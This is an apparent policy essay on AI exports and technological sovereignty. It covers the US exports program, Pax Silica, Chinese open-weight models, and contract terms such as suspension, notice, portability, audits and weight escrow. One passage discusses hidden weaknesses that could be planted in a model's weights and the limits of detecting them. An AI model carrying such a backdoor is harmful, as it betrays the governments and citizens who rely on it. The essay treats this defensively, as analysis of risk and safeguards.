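The American AI Exports Program packages models with everything needed to run them. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) called for groups of companies to offer five layers together: chips and data centres, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity and applications. American diplomats then present the approved packages to foreign buyers as a menu. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

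In November the Commerce Department approved 33 packages. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). By then the department had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that approved packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

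The rules for sellers are mostly about ownership. Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to a model. An open-weight model from a friendly country qualifies if an American-owned company deploys and supports it. No package may contain an open-weight model from a company based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Subcontractors may not come from these countries either. In exceptional cases, a package can include a foreign developer's own model, but only for sale in that developer's home country. This exception helps a government that wants both American chips and its own national model.

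A buyer that takes all five layers from one group would need a long time to replace them, because it would have to change its chips, data systems, models, security and applications together. The programme lets buyers take only some of the layers, and a buyer worried about leverage should do so. The International Trade Administration has said that approval does not ensure an export licence, so the buyer still depends on the Commerce Department after choosing its layers.

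The department weighs four things when it approves a package: compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the president's export order, national security and cybersecurity. The national security criterion covers who will use the product and for what. The criteria do not include human rights or protection for the buyer if Washington later suspends a licence.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and keep it from becoming a way to approve deals companies would make anyway. The case of G42, which gave up Chinese equipment to get American chips, supports their argument. A condition can change a client's behaviour only if the programme supplies something the client needs and the market would not provide.

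A new agreement with Qatar fits their advice better. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 23 November 2026) sets out plans to license up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies, which must obey orders from Washington. The agreement regulates physical and remote access and requires sellers and operators to check who their customers are, while the Bureau of Industry and Security monitors compliance. The announcement does not specify what happens if Qatar breaks the terms.

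### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of states that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and AI. Its founders, including Britain, Japan, Israel and the Emirates, signed a declaration in December 2025, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. By its second summit, in June 2026, the group included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

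At that summit, 35 economies signed a joint statement. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) lists promises to explore joint exports of AI systems and to widen access to compute. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes another project, which would speed up the handling of valuable AI goods that partners ship through Panama. Critics complain that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best available forum of its kind.

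Membership in Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains, did not protect access to American models in June. Britain and Japan had signed the declaration six months earlier, and their citizens lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else's. The EU joined while a US order still barred its citizens from two American models; the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June.

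Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported a few days later that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't".

### Chinese weights as a substitute

Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, so a government that wants to hold its own weights will often start with theirs. Once the government has downloaded the weights, the Chinese state cannot cut off its access. The developer also does not see what the government's officials type, as long as they run the model on their own machines and not through the developer's website.

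Another risk is that these models could contain a hidden weakness. A client can test how a model behaves, but nobody can yet inspect hundreds of billions of weights and rule out such a flaw. Crypto AG's customers kept their machines in locked rooms but still lost their secrets because of a weakness in the design. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted one in a published model, and thousands of outside engineers are free to look. Some Chinese models avoid or slant their answers on subjects that Beijing censors. A ministry should test for that too, and can train some of it away.

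On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers restricted models that a company deploys overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and the ministry would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

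If Beijing adopts the draft, a Chinese company would need its government's permission to run a restricted model in a foreign ministry's data centre, much as NSO needs Israel's permission to export its spyware. A ministry that had already downloaded Qwen would be unaffected. Beijing could only withhold the next generation of models from it, just as Washington can only withhold the next generation of chips from a country that owns its chips. To do that, Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing new weights, and they would lose the foreign users they have worked to attract. The draft's lenient treatment of open-source releases suggests that the commerce ministry doesn't want that.

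For now, open-weight models weaken every supplier's leverage over governments that need AI for ordinary office work. They help a government much less when it needs the best model. For example, a police force or hospital network attacked with a model like Mythos 5 would not be reassured by having an open-weight model several months older.

Published models also weaken restraints on abuse. Any security service with enough chips can now use one to attempt the profiling that Geedge's researchers had in mind, and the developer will not know.

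### Suspension, notice and the right to leave

A contract cannot remove a supplier's power to cut off a client, but it can limit when and how the supplier uses that power, starting with published grounds for suspension. Sandvine's licence in Belarus included such grounds, which gave the company a reason to leave but did not require it to leave promptly. For published grounds to protect against abuse by a client, someone outside the company must be able to trigger a suspension.

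They do more to reassure clients. If a contract allows suspension only for listed reasons, a supplier that suspends service to extract a trade concession openly breaches it, and every other client will notice. But the supplier's own government is not a party to the contract, and the Commerce Department did not even publish its June order.

After Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, Washington repaired some of the damage to trust by publishing more of its rules. Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary at the time, recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the Obama administration declassified documents, appointed an independent review board and, in 2014, added safeguards for foreigners. He also notes that companies began to report how many data requests they received. European courts have still struck down two agreements on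 data transfers since then. Similar openness about AI suspensions would probably help, but it is unlikely to restore confidence by itself.

Notice periods help legitimate clients but also give abusive ones time to move their data. Unit 8200 apparently used the seven weeks before Microsoft acted to move its recordings elsewhere, so a guaranteed delay would have protected the conduct that Microsoft objected to. For the health ministry, three months' notice cuts the loss from a state-ordered cut-off by $9 million and harms nobody. A sensible contract would promise long notice when a supplier leaves for commercial reasons or retires a model, and allow an immediate freeze when there is documented evidence of serious abuse. During a freeze, the client should still be able to read and copy its files, unless the files are themselves the product of the abuse.

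Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026), in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, propose four further terms for contracts on critical technology: continued access, portability, fallback access to essential assets if the service ends, and real penalties if the supplier makes the technology unavailable. They concede that a large customer has less influence when a government acts on security grounds. Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from delivering. A supplier that agreed to pay even then would be insuring its customers against its own government's actions, and would charge for it. The prospect of paying might still make the supplier lobby harder against an order, as Nvidia has lobbied over chips.

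Portability has the best record of any of these terms. Unit 8200 could take its audio files elsewhere, whereas Lahore's police had to go back to Huawei because their system was proprietary. A client using a frontier model should keep its prompts, its logs, its test questions and the examples it used to adapt the model, all in ordinary file formats. It won't be able to take the adapted weights if the developer keeps them secret, but it can use the examples to adapt a rival's model in weeks and the test questions to check whether that model is good enough.

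An abusive agency can also use portable data to leave its supplier, but this drawback is small because an agency that cares enough about its surveillance will keep copies whatever the contract says.

### Who may look inside

Malta's contract kept Huawei's staff out altogether, while Intellexa's engineers opened live customer systems, apparently without asking. A client that lets a supplier run a model locally could insist on a middle course, in which a named official approves each remote session and the client keeps a recording of it. This would have exposed Intellexa's access, but it would slow repairs and would not deal with a flaw in the product itself.

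A client can at least demand proof that it is getting the same model as everyone else. Crypto AG's customers could not tell whether their machines were secure or weakened. If the supplier runs the model, an auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of its weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that independent testers examined. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if even one weight does. The check takes little computation and does not reveal the weights.

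Ecuador's auditors lacked rights over the whole chain of companies when they examined ECU-911. An audit clause for AI should therefore bind the cloud company and the local partner as well as the developer.

Italy's intelligence services refused a check by Paragon, according to the company, but they did answer to their own parliament's intelligence committee. A foreign developer seeking assurance about a democratic client's conduct may therefore get further by asking for a report from such a committee, or from a data protection authority, than by asking to read the logs itself. This will not work where the president controls both the parliament and the authority.

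The White House's September request about Britain's AI Security Institute showed that a foreign auditor could also lose early access to American models. A contract that names a foreign auditor should therefore name a substitute too.

### Conditions against repression

If the buying pattern that Beraja and colleagues found holds for frontier models, the clients most likely to misuse a model may also want it most during unrest. A ban on using the model to track or punish political opponents is therefore very important, but contract terms alone did not restrain Sandvine's client in Belarus or several of NSO's clients.

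Israel did better when it built the condition into the product by blocking American phone numbers. A developer can similarly build in refusals and automatically check the model's inputs and outputs. A request to rank activists by how dangerous they are is easy to recognise, but most repression would involve requests that are harder to recognise, such as matching two spreadsheets of names.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that the company's red lines are more enforceable under that contract because the model runs only in the cloud and never on the military's own devices, OpenAI's safety checks stay in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The client was the American government, which trusts an American company more than most foreign governments would. Anthropic had already lost the same client by insisting on its own limits, so a supplier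 can lose a contract over its conditions even at home.

### A switch that one side needs and the other fears

OpenAI's three safeguards closely match what worries foreign clients. The supplier can cut off a cloud-only model overnight, safety checks involve reading the client's requests, and cleared American staff are foreigners with access to another state's work. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has the opposite purpose. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, it would rate the sovereignty of cloud and AI systems on four levels and ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. Both positions are reasonable, but one contract cannot fully satisfy both.

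Some designs reduce the conflict. For a supplier-run copy, the automatic checks could run inside the client's data centre and send the supplier only the requests they flag, so the supplier's staff would never see ordinary work. The client would have to trust that the filter flags only what the contract describes, though an auditor could test this with sample requests. A contract might also require the supplier to get the agreement of a court or agency, named in advance by both sides, before a suspension. That would slow the supplier's home state if it tried to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, though the state could still order the supplier to ignore the requirement.

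A bolder option is for the developer to leave its model weights with a third party, who would release them to the client if service stopped for any reason outside the published grounds. Software customers sometimes make the same arrangement for source code in case the vendor goes bankrupt. The client could then replace the service within weeks. But the weights of a model that can find flaws in most software would be a target for every intelligence service, and the US government would surely treat leaving them with a custodian abroad as an export. The arrangement is more realistic for older models that the developer has already replaced, but these are about as good as the best open weights, so the client would gain less.

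The right balance also depends on which part of the government is buying. A health ministry has little scope for repression and a strong interest in keeping the service, so a supplier risks little by giving it long notice, a local copy and checks that report only flagged requests. The same terms are much riskier for an interior ministry, which has more scope for repression. Carter and Carter's results for autocracies suggest that a supplier should also consider what kind of state is buying.

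### Security, autonomy or human rights first

People who put security first want the strongest models to stay where their developers can monitor and withdraw them. OpenAI's security paper lists keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America as one of its three principles. The case is strong for models like Mythos 5, because nobody can recall stolen weights, but much weaker for models used to draft letters, which a published Chinese model already does well. Kerry adds that security measures can be self-defeating, since the United States cannot sell its AI to the world while refusing foreigners its most advanced models. He counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own, and much of that money will go to reducing dependence on American suppliers.

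Those who value a client's autonomy most want it to keep alternatives ready. Ballesteros and Lundblad want European governments to be able to run different models for different tasks, and oppose buying less capable products just because they are European. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed. The health ministry's figures support the first approach, because a tested backup works whatever Washington decides, while a role in setting the controls helps only as far as Washington is willing to listen. Neither approach protects the people the client governs, and the Emirates used Pegasus against their own critics.

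Human rights groups such as Amnesty International and the EFF focus on the people under surveillance. In effect, they want suppliers to keep the ability to cut off customers and to use it sooner. The record only partly supports this approach, because Pakistan's firewall and Xinjiang's police software survived the loss of their first suppliers, and open weights will make models even easier to replace. The groups' argument is strongest when no other product is as good, as with the best spyware and, for a few months at a time, the best models.

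A supplier could sell its newest models to police and intelligence agencies only as hosted access, let an independent auditor read the logs, and suspend access for abuse without notice. Some agencies would refuse and run a Chinese model on their own machines. That model would be somewhat weaker, and the supplier's engineers would not be helping them use it.
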